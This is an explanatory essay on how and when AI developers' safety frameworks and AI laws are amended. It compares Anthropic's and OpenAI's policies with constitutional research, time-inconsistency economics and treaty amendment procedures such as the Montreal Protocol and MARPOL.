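# Revising AI governance frameworks: when to amend, how to amend, and how to keep core commitments through repeated change

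## What an AI governance framework is and what counts as revising it

An AI governance framework is a written set of rules, thresholds and duties that a company or government uses to manage risks from artificial intelligence. The people who write these frameworks worry mostly about severe harms, such as AI systems helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out large cyberattacks or escaping their developers' control. The American developer Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions, five of them in 2026.

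Frequent revision is normal in this field. AI models gain new abilities within months and tests for dangerous abilities are immature, so a rule that suits one generation of models can be wrong for the next. But a framework is also a promise, and people outside the company or government that made it need to be able to tell whether a change still keeps it.

### Company policies, codes of practice and statutes

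A company safety policy is a set of rules that a developer writes for itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks from its models and decides whether to keep developing and deploying them. It also commits the company to publishing a report on those risks every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of the company's directors.

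OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI commits not to deploy models that are highly capable in these areas until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

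Statutes bind companies whether or not they agree. The EU AI Act sets duties for those who build, sell or use AI systems in the European Union, with stricter duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must approve changes to its main text, but the European Commission can adjust certain details alone. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The California legislature can amend the law, and each developer can amend its own framework.

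A code of practice falls between a company's own promise and the law, because outsiders write it but the company chooses whether to sign. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models into practical measures, and a developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code at the invitation of the Commission's AI Office. The Office also oversees its review, and no signatory can change the Code alone.

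These layers overlap inside a single company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the document required by SB 53 and the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, it said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, so the company now maintains both. The two differ in places, including the scale of harm they cover. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

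The two documents also have different procedures for making changes. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company must publish its reasons for any material update within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework has no such deadline. Both documents define the top level of cyberattack ability in nearly the same words, so if OpenAI changed that threshold in only one of them, it would have two different thresholds for the same danger. To avoid this, it would have to amend each document under its own procedure.

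### The if-then form

Most company policies began as conditional promises. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stronger protection, the company must have named safeguards in place before going further.

OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is a simple example. If a model gives a novice (anyone with basic technical training in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, then OpenAI must put a set of security controls in place. It must also have safeguards against misuse working before it releases the model outside the company.

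OpenAI takes several steps between the two halves. It first runs automated tests. For each test, it has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Staff compile the results into a report. The Safety Advisory Group weighs that report with any other evidence, and may ask for deeper study, such as trials by human experts, before judging whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, another report lists the ways the harm could occur and the safeguards against each. The group then recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

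The promise not to deploy without adequate safeguards is the core commitment here, which gives the framework its purpose. The tests, scores and list of security controls are parameters, details that serve the commitment and may need frequent updating. Changing a parameter can still weaken the commitment. If OpenAI doubled the score that counts as a warning, the commitment's wording would stay the same, but a model might never score high enough to trigger it.

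Some policies no longer have the plain if-then form. In version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept capability thresholds but separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow those recommendations unless competitors do or it has a clear lead. It has also stopped listing specific controls for future models, which it found too rigid, and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

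### Five events that people confuse

Suppose a company promises to "test every model every three months". Five different things can happen to this rule, and in conversation people may call all of them "changing the policy".

| Event | What happens to the invented rule | The text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The board votes to replace "three months" with "six months". | New wording, same document |
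| Reinterpretation | An officer decides that "every model" means every model on sale to the public, so internal models go untested. | Unchanged |
| Waiver | An officer with the power to do so excuses one model from the March tests, in advance and for a stated reason. | Unchanged, and in force for all other models |
| Non-compliance | The testing team finishes three weeks late and nobody had given permission. | Unchanged, and broken |
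| Replacement | The company withdraws the whole policy and adopts another, with a yearly safety report and no fixed tests. | A different document |

Anthropic's record comes close to this invented case. Its early policy set a three-month interval for evaluations. Anthropic (2026), on the web page where it logs updates to the policy, lists four ways it fell short of the letter of its rules during the first year, including finishing a round of evaluations three days late. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, extended the interval to six months. The lateness was non-compliance, and the longer interval was an amendment that does not undo the breach. Anthropic said it made the change because the shorter interval pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. That reason is plausible, but almost any team would say the same about a deadline it had missed, so it matters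 that Anthropic disclosed the breach along with the new rule.

A company that breaks its own framework should first change its conduct, because a rule that is always rewritten after a breach doesn't constrain the company. Under the EU Code, for instance, OpenAI undertakes to draw up a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to its framework, and to update the framework as appropriate.

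Reinterpretation is harder to spot. Anthropic also replaced the placeholder tasks that its early policy specified for testing autonomy, without amending the text. It had read the policy as allowing this, but later conceded that an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment too, in which case it had broken the rule. Outsiders could not have detected the change from the document, because a redline shows only altered wording. Reinterpretation is also easier than amendment. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means, whereas a change of wording needs the board's approval. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group has the final say, in unclear cases, on whether the framework covers a model.

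Sometimes an amendment settles a disputed reading. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, and readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI abilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1 the company specified the first meaning and called the change a clarification. For anyone who had assumed the second, the change made the threshold harder to reach, because researchers can double their output without doubling the pace of progress. "Clarification" describes the company's intention, so a reader judging the change still has to compare what each reading would have required.

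A waiver is granted by someone entitled to excuse the company from a duty, before that duty falls due. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. Such an adjustment would change what the framework requires in practice without changing its text.

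Anthropic handles the problem differently. When it describes its protective measures in a risk report, it promises either to keep to them or to track and report noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. A temporary departure therefore needs no waiver and becomes a breach only if the company fails to report it. This wording is honest and gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack, but it also replaces what might have been a duty to maintain a safeguard with a duty to report departures afterwards.

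Replacement shades into amendment, and the formal procedure may not separate them: under Anthropic's current policy the same board approval covers a corrected footnote and a complete rewrite. The practical difference is whether a reader can trace each old duty to its successor. Anthropic called version 3.0, of February 2026, a comprehensive rewrite. Its log offers redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but none for 3.0, where a redline would presumably have struck out most of the page. OpenAI may be heading the same way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattack ability. (Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models.)

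### Drift by amendment and drift by inaction

A framework can also lose its force gradually. Drift by amendment is the loss of a core commitment through a series of changes that each looked acceptable alone. Suppose the company with the invented rule first extends its testing interval from three months to six because testing takes longer than expected. A year later, it changes "every model" to "every major model" to spare staff from testing trivial updates. Then it replaces "test" with "assess" because some risks are hard to test for. After these changes, the company can comply by reading some documents about its largest model twice a year.

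Drift by inaction happens when a rule loses its effect because its text stays the same while circumstances change. Political scientists such as Jacob Hacker call this "policy drift" and have studied it mostly in social policy. The standard example is a minimum wage fixed in dollars, which protects workers less as prices rise if the legislature does nothing. The invented testing rule could drift in the same way. If the company releases two models a year, a test every three months catches each one early. If it starts releasing an improved version every week, a dozen versions can reach the public between tests while the company still complies with the rule.

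OpenAI said it revised its framework in 2025 partly because advances in reasoning had allowed it to improve models more often and with less new training, and it wanted automated tests that could keep up.

Careful drafting can prevent some of the drift that occurs when nobody revises a framework. OpenAI measures the help that a model gives a novice weapon-maker against the tools available in 2021. Had it written "against currently available tools", the threshold would have risen every year as ordinary software and rival models improved, even if the text stayed the same. Anthropic does the same in its threshold for novel weapons, where its example of the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

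The remedies for the two kinds of drift conflict. Making a text hard to amend protects it from erosion by small changes but lets it fall out of date as the world changes, and making it easy to amend does the reverse.

### Changing the text and staying bound by it

Unlike legislators, who mostly bind other people, a company that writes its own safety policy binds itself. It also keeps the power to interpret, amend and replace the policy. Anthropic calls its policy a living document, and the same phrase appears in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). On the loosest reading, the phrase means that a company may edit its policy as soon as the policy becomes inconvenient.

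Refusing to revise commitments isn't a solution, though. Commenting on Anthropic's rewrite, GovAI judged it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That seems right, since such commitments mislead anyone who relies on them, but a company can be honest about each commitment it drops and still end up with very few. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate measures to compensate.

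If a company can change its own AI governance framework, the framework can bind it only by restricting how it makes changes. For example, the company may need consent from someone with different interests, have to publish its reasons, or have to wait before a relaxed rule takes effect. These restrictions also slow down the corrections the framework needs as the technology changes. The revision process therefore has to let the framework change fast enough to stay useful while still binding the company.

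## The cost of revising too rarely and the cost of revising too often

James Madison wanted to avoid making the US Constitution so easy to amend that it would be "too mutable", or so hard to amend that it might "perpetuate its discovered faults", as quoted in a book review on the history site Bunk. AI frameworks face the same two risks over much shorter periods. A test can go out of date in little more than a year, and a company's board can rewrite its policy at a single meeting.

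### How an unrevised text goes stale

A test can identify which models need stronger safeguards only while some models score high and others low. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score near the maximum, because the results no longer show further progress.

A benchmark can saturate quickly. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and in June 2026 published a corrected set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems in this tier.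 The correction explains little of the rise. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, and every error caused right answers to be marked wrong, the early score on the sound problems would still have been under 10%.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that developers used to compare their coding models, became unreliable for more complicated reasons. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can inflate scores. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set) had faulty checks that reject correct solutions, which lowers scores.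 A company that had tied a safety threshold to this benchmark could not have known whether a given score was too high or too low.

FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified give only a rough idea of how fast a test of weapons knowledge becomes saturated, because they measure general skill. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has also run out of tasks that are long enough. A company that reviewed its framework once a year might have had only one chance to replace FrontierMath between its launch and its saturation.

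Saturation changes how a framework works even though the wording stays the same. Once every new model reaches the warning score OpenAI has set for a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and the Safety Advisory Group has to decide each case on other evidence. Every model then gets a closer look, but staff who see the same warning each time are likely to start treating it as routine. And if a company has been citing low scores as evidence that its models are safe, it loses that evidence.

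A framework also becomes outdated when its threat model, the list of ways harm might occur, leaves out a new risk. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, said regulators have traditionally looked at whether a product is safe and whether it works, while new technologies raise questions about privacy and autonomy that fall outside that remit. An AI framework could have a similar gap. Suppose its tests covered only one person asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack. The company could pass every test and learn nothing about what several hundred AI agents can do when they divide an attack among themselves.

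Duties can also outlive the practices they regulate. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) point out in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* that Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. Old articles about telegraphs do little damage, but outdated wording in an AI framework can do more, because a duty that takes effect when a company "trains a new model" may never apply if the company keeps improving an old one.

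### Why rule-makers fall behind

Marchant calls the underlying difficulty the pacing problem, meaning that technology moves faster than the people who govern it. His chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* attributes the problem both to the accelerating pace of technology and to legislatures that are often gridlocked and courts that are slow. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules.

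Slow revision is less of a problem for company policies. Anthropic's, for example, went through nine versions in under three years. A company can still fall behind if nobody is responsible for noticing when a rule has stopped working, but once someone notices, the company can change the text quickly.

David Collingridge described a different obstacle in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to choose the right controls. Once experience has taught them enough, people and institutions have already adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

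A developer that is about to sell its first AI agents could forbid almost any use of them without losing much, but it doesn't yet know which uses are dangerous. Two years later, it can learn this from incident reports, but it also has customers whose businesses depend on the agents and a sales department that will argue against new restrictions.

Faster revision addresses only part of the Collingridge dilemma. A legislature that could pass laws overnight would escape the pacing problem, but it would still lack knowledge early and face organised opposition late. *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, therefore seems to oversimplify when it treats the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct later, and those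 who write a framework can follow him by making future restrictions easier to introduce. For example, they might tell customers from the start that the company will withdraw a feature if certain evidence appears.

### Promises that their author can rewrite

Frequent revision can make a framework less useful to regulators, rival companies and customers, who use it to plan around what a developer will do. They have little reason to rely on a promise that the developer can rewrite as soon as it becomes hard to keep, even if the developer has never broken its word.

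Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best in advance but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the government's best course is to pay for dams and levees. Even if the government announces that it will never build them, people who understand its incentives will build houses anyway, and the government will then protect the houses. A law against building on the plain prevents this.

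Suppose an AI developer promises in January not to release any model that helps novices make biological weapons until a particular safeguard works. A regulator responds by holding off on a strict rule, and a rival makes the same promise. These responses are worth 10 units to the developer. In September, shortly before the planned launch, its new model proves able to help novices make such weapons. The safeguard is late, and waiting for it would cost the developer 6 units in lost sales.

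In January, the promise is worth making and keeping, because the developer gains 10 and loses 6. By September the developer already has the 10. It can keep the promise and end up with 4, or amend it, launch on time and end up with 10, so it amends. But the regulator and the rival can work this out in January, and if they do, they won't respond to the promise. The developer then gains nothing from making it, whereas a developer that was unable to amend would have gained 4.

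Kydland and Prescott state the general case with two periods. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the policymaker's choices in each period, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the choices of everyone else. Everyone's welfare together is $S(x_1, x_2, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. What people do in the first period depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, so $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, and in the second period $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose $\pi_2$ treats $x_1$ as settled and picks the policy for which

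$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

A policymaker who can commit in advance also counts the effect of the later policy on the earlier choices, and so sets a longer sum to zero:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

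The added term is the value of other people's reliance. It vanishes if nobody's early choices depend on the later policy, or if those choices don't affect welfare. Otherwise, choosing what looks best at each moment gives a worse result overall. This holds even though Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who shares society's goals and takes the whole future into account. It also holds if other people can only partly foresee the later policy.

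The September example leaves out the developer's later launches. If amending the promise once means that nobody relies on the developer again, it may lose 10 units at every later launch to save 6 now, which makes keeping the promise the better choice. Reputation can therefore partly substitute for a binding rule. It is a weaker substitute when a company thinks that one launch will decide its future, a belief that may be common in a fast race between developers.

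Some September amendments are correct. The developer may have discovered that its test was faulty and that the model is harmless. But outsiders see a company relaxing a rule just before a launch, as they would if it had given in to temptation. Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency still allows policies that depend on events, so a developer could promise in January to drop the safeguard if an outside evaluator finds the test invalid. That promise would still be binding, whereas people lose their reason to rely on the developer if it invents the exception in September.

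The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which made some safety measures depend on what competitors do. A conditional promise is easier to believe than an unconditional one, because the company has stated its exception in advance. But Anthropic introduced this exception by withdrawing a stronger promise, and anyone deciding how far to rely on the new text has to take that into account.

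### What constitutional scholars found

AI frameworks are too few and too young for anyone to measure how amendment rules affect them. National constitutions have a much longer record. The best-known study, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009), found that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years.

In a 2007 working paper, Elkins and colleagues identified 792 constitutions in independent states from 1789 to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. The researchers counted a change as an amendment if the people making it followed the constitution's own procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. The mean lifespan was 17 years. About 7% of constitutions lasted less than two years, and the researchers estimated that 19% would last at least 50.

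They then fitted a survival model, which estimates the chance that a constitution ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The model included shocks such as wars and coups, features of the country such as its wealth and age, and features of the constitution itself, including how easy it was to amend. A turbulent country may amend its constitution often even when the procedure is hard, so they first estimated how much each feature of the procedure, such as the size of the required majority, affected the chance of an amendment in any year. From this they calculated how often each constitution would be amended if its country were average in every other way.

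A constitution that was one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. The researchers' explanation is that a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows can amend it if that is easy, but may discard it entirely if amendment is hard.

An amendment can keep a constitution in force while removing a limit it contained. The paper gives examples of presidents who wanted to stay in office. In Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, presidents obtained amendments that lifted the limits on their terms, and the constitutions remained in force. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez could not use the amendment procedure because of opposition in the legislature, so he oversaw a new constitution with a longer presidential term. The survival model counts only Venezuela's constitution as a death, though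 all four countries loosened the limit on the president. Someone worried about an AI developer's core commitments needs to know whether the limits themselves last, and the figures of 70% and 13% don't measure that.

Friedman (2014), in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, shows that the 2009 book allows for this danger, since it holds that too much flexibility undermines the idea of a constitution as a set of stable limits on ordinary politics. According to the book, it also helps a constitution last if many social groups take part in writing and maintaining it, and if it covers its subjects in specific detail. In the 2007 data, longer constitutions lasted slightly longer than shorter ones, although detail might seem to make a text go out of date sooner and the researchers had expected the opposite. The book's explanation is that a detailed text gives people a clearer shared idea of what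 counts as a breach, and more reason to keep the text up to date.

Friedman applies the idea to New Hampshire. Its 1776 constitution was little more than an outline, with no procedure for amendment. It lasted eight years, though it was only meant to last until the war with Britain ended. The 1784 constitution required a new convention every seven years. The 1791 convention revised the text so thoroughly that voters refused to call another for decades. Friedman describes his essay as preliminary and anecdotal, but New Hampshire's voters had a regular chance to revise their constitution and usually declined it, so a duty to consider changes need not produce constant change.

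Later work has weakened the claim that amendment rules are decisive. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton report that the rule predicts constitutional change less well than what they call amendment culture, a country's shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable. A review essay, *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), notes that other scholars had severely criticised the 2009 book's statistical methods, and that Ginsburg and Melton came to accept that existing measures of amendment difficulty agree poorly with one another. The essay uses Greece as an example of a rule that doesn't work as intended. The Greek constitution requires a general election between two parliamentary votes on an amendment, to give the people a say, but voters choose a party on its general programme and pay little attention to the amendment.

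This later finding may apply to companies better than the survival figures do. If habit matters more than procedure among states, outsiders could learn more from a developer's record of past amendments than from the approval rule in its policy. This remains a guess until someone tests it on companies.

The comparison with companies has other limits. Elkins and colleagues argue that a written constitution works by helping citizens and officials agree on what counts as a violation, so that they can resist it together. A company's policy can also help outsiders notice a breach, but most outsiders have no vote and no power to remove the chief executive. A president who replaces a constitution outside its procedure takes a serious political risk, whereas Anthropic's board can replace its policy by an ordinary vote. Making amendment easier therefore can't protect a company's policy from the unlawful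 replacement that ends constitutions, because the company's leaders never need to go outside the procedure.

The researchers' reasoning about the pace of change is more useful. They argue that no single level of flexibility suits every constitution. A rigid text can work well if it fits its society at the start and technology changes slowly, but the same text may work badly when technology changes quickly.

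### A simple model of the review interval

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the speed of change affects the best interval between revisions.

Suppose each revision costs $K$, which covers staff time, outside consultation and the work of retraining everyone who applies the rules. Just after a revision the framework fits the technology perfectly. From then on, the monthly cost of being out of date rises by $g$ every month. If the company revises every $T$ months, the staleness cost over one cycle adds up to $gT^2/2$, which is $gT/2$ per month. Spreading the cost of the revision over the same cycle adds $K/T$ per month. The total cost per month is therefore

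$$C(T) = \frac{K}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}.$$

A longer interval lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so $-K/T^2 + g/2 = 0$, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{g}}.$$

With $K = 8$ and $g = 1$, the best interval is 4 months. The table gives the monthly cost of that interval and several others.

| Months between revisions | Cost of revising, per month | Cost of staleness, per month | Total per month |
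|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

Revising twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, raises the total by only a quarter. The square root also softens the effect of faster change. If the technology moves four times as fast, so that $g = 4$, the best interval only halves, from 4 months to 2. Even at that interval, though, the total is 8 a month, twice as much as before. Reducing the burden of each revision helps more. If the company can bring $K$ down from 8 to 2 while $g$ stays at 1, the best interval is again 2 months, but the total falls to 2 a month.

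Anthropic's nine versions also average roughly one every four months. This match is a coincidence and doesn't support the model, because nobody has measured $K$ or $g$ for a real framework.

The model's worst omission is credibility. It includes only the labour of revising, but each revision can also give outsiders a reason to stop relying on the text. Adding 10 units of lost trust to the 8 units of work would raise $K$ to 18 and lengthen the best interval to 6 months, but a fixed amount can't capture how differently revisions affect trust. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one may increase trust, while weakening a core commitment a week before a launch could destroy most of it at once. Small changes can also add up to a large loss that no single revision would reveal. And if Kydland and Prescott are right, the company loses some trust before it revises anything, because other people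 discount a promise as soon as they see that the company is free to rewrite it.

In practice, staleness also grows unevenly. A framework may fit well for months and then fail within a week, when a new AI model proves to have an ability nobody had tested for. A fixed schedule can't account for that, so a company also needs a way to start a review early. In the model of revision costs, every revision works perfectly, but a hurried one may introduce new mistakes. The model also treats reviewing and revising as the same event. A company could review its rules every four months and change them only when it found a reason to, which would keep the text current with fewer rewrites.

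Finally, the model uses one value of $g$ for the whole document, although some parts age much faster than others. A test score can be useless within a year, while a promise not to release dangerous models without safeguards may need no change for decades. If $g$ is 1 for the test and 0.01 for the promise, and revising either one costs 8, the best interval is 4 months for the test and 40 months for the promise, before counting any loss of trust.

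## Deciding which parts may change and how hard each should be to change

Test scores go out of date much faster than core commitments, so a single amendment rule for a whole framework will be too slow for the scores or too easy for the commitments. Drafters can instead sort the provisions into tiers and give each tier its own procedure. Constitution writers also choose between single and tiered rules. *Formalism and Democracy in the Design of Amendment Rules* (Landau, 2020), a review of a book by the constitutional scholar Richard Albert, lists this choice as a design issue, along with the role of time.

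An AI framework divides fairly naturally into three tiers. The purpose and core commitments should be hardest to change. Test methods, scores and intervals should be easiest, because staff will need to correct them often. Capability thresholds fall in between, because they depend on facts about AI that people are still learning but also determine when the core commitments apply.

### Tools for entrenching a provision

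Entrenchment means making a provision harder to change than the rest of the text. *Does Content Count* (Oakley, 2024), a study of entrenchment in New Zealand, sorts the devices by whether they require a legislature to use particular words, take extra time, or get more people to agree.

Canada's 1960 Bill of Rights requires any law that departs from it to state that the law applies "notwithstanding" the Bill. A company could easily copy this by requiring any amendment that weakens a core commitment to open with a sentence stating that it does so.

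New Zealand makes a few electoral rules, including the voting age and the term of Parliament, harder to change by requiring 75% of the House of Representatives or a majority in a referendum. A larger majority helps only if the people voting have different interests. If every member of a company board owes their seat to the chief executive, for example, the chief executive may get nine votes as easily as five.

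Requiring the consent of an independent body deals with this, as long as the people who want the change can't choose its members. South Africa's original constitution protected the voting rights of non-white citizens in the Cape unless two-thirds of both houses of parliament, sitting together, agreed to remove them. In 1952 the country's highest court struck down an attempt to remove them by simple majorities. The government then enlarged the upper house and filled it with supporters, which gave it the two-thirds it needed.

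If changes take effect only after a six-month waiting period, relaxing a safeguard in September won't help a developer release a product in October. Emergency restrictions shouldn't have to wait, so the delay should apply only to relaxations. Requiring two votes some time apart adds a further check, because the directors must support the change again after the deadline that prompted it has passed.

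A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless someone renews it. In 1994 the United States banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. In an AI framework, sunset clauses therefore suit exemptions better than protections. If a company excuses research models from some tests until June, it has to argue for the exemption again to keep it, and the tests resume if everyone forgets.

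A non-regression clause forbids amendments that lower the overall level of protection. The EU AI Act applies one to some changes that the Commission can make alone. Such a clause still lets drafters rearrange safeguards, but "overall" is hard to apply. If a company drops a test and adds a security control, someone has to judge whether the control makes up for the lost test, and without an outside judge the company decides for itself.

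### The Montreal Protocol's two routes

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits chemicals that damage the layer of the atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet radiation. Because the science was expected to develop, the protocol gives its parties a fast route for "adjustments". It also has a slower route for "amendments", taken from its parent treaty, the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985).

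| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Limits and timetables for chemicals already on the protocol's lists, and the figures for how much harm each one does | Other parts of the protocol; also the route for adding a chemical |
| Notice before the meeting | Six months | Six months |
| Vote, if consensus fails | Two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others | Two-thirds of the parties voting |
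| Further consent | None | Each country decides whether to ratify |
| Who is bound | All parties | Only the countries that ratify |
| Start | Six months after formal notice of the decision, unless the parties choose another date | Ninety days after two-thirds of the parties have ratified, unless the protocol provides otherwise |

Suppose 150 countries, 100 of them developing, vote on an adjustment. It needs two-thirds of the votes, or 100, to pass. If every developing country votes for it and every other country votes against it, it still fails, because it also needs votes from 26 of the other 50. Neither group can impose tighter limits on the other. An adjustment that passes binds all the countries, including those that voted against it.

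Adjustments can range from tiny to drastic. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 the parties replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the rule limiting HCFCs, a family of substitutes for the worst ozone-destroying chemicals. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, which caused most of the damage, by the end of the 1990s. The parties used adjustments to change this to a complete phase-out from 1996.

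Requiring ratification can delay changes for years. In 1997, UNEP's *Decision IX/10* noted that many parties had yet to ratify amendments from 1990 and 1992. The meeting that adopted this decision also adopted new adjustments and a further amendment. According to the United Nations notice to governments, the adjustments would take effect six months later without ratification.

Countries gave up a good deal of control by letting a majority bind them, but they knew which chemicals the majority could regulate. A company could set a similar limit by letting its safety staff change how they test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but allowing only the board to add or remove a whole area of risk.

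The Vienna Convention also guards against major changes being slipped into a technical annex. It restricts annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. If a change to an annex would require amending the main text, the change cannot take effect until that amendment does. An AI framework could adopt this rule almost word for word.

### MARPOL and silence as consent

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has a different fast route, set out in *Article 16 Amendments*. Member states of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopt changes to the treaty's technical annexes by a two-thirds vote of the parties present. They then set a date, at least ten months away, on which every government will count as having accepted the change. Governments can block the change before that date if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors'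 merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, the change takes effect six months after that date.

The IMO used this procedure, called tacit acceptance, in a resolution that set 1 September 2017 as the acceptance date for new rules on fuel data, with entry into force on 1 March 2018. An earlier change, *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, took effect on 1 August 2005 after no government had objected. BIMCO (2025), a shipping association, values the procedure because amendments take effect at least sixteen months after adoption, and shipowners learn the date well in advance.

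Tacit acceptance differs from ordinary ratification in how it counts governments that do nothing. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties with fleets of equal size, and after a change is adopted, 30 accept it, 40 object and 80 never reply. Under tacit acceptance, the change takes effect because blocking it takes 50 objections. If the treaty instead required two-thirds of the parties to accept explicitly, the change would fail because it would be 70 acceptances short.

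Tacit acceptance works best for changes that few people care about. But in 2025 governments tried to use it for a package of climate rules that included the first global charge on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. Several delegations wanted explicit acceptance instead, by two-thirds of governments representing at least half of world tonnage, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. The United States threatened sanctions against countries that backed the charge, and governments postponed the decision for a year. In December 2026 they postponed it again, into 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

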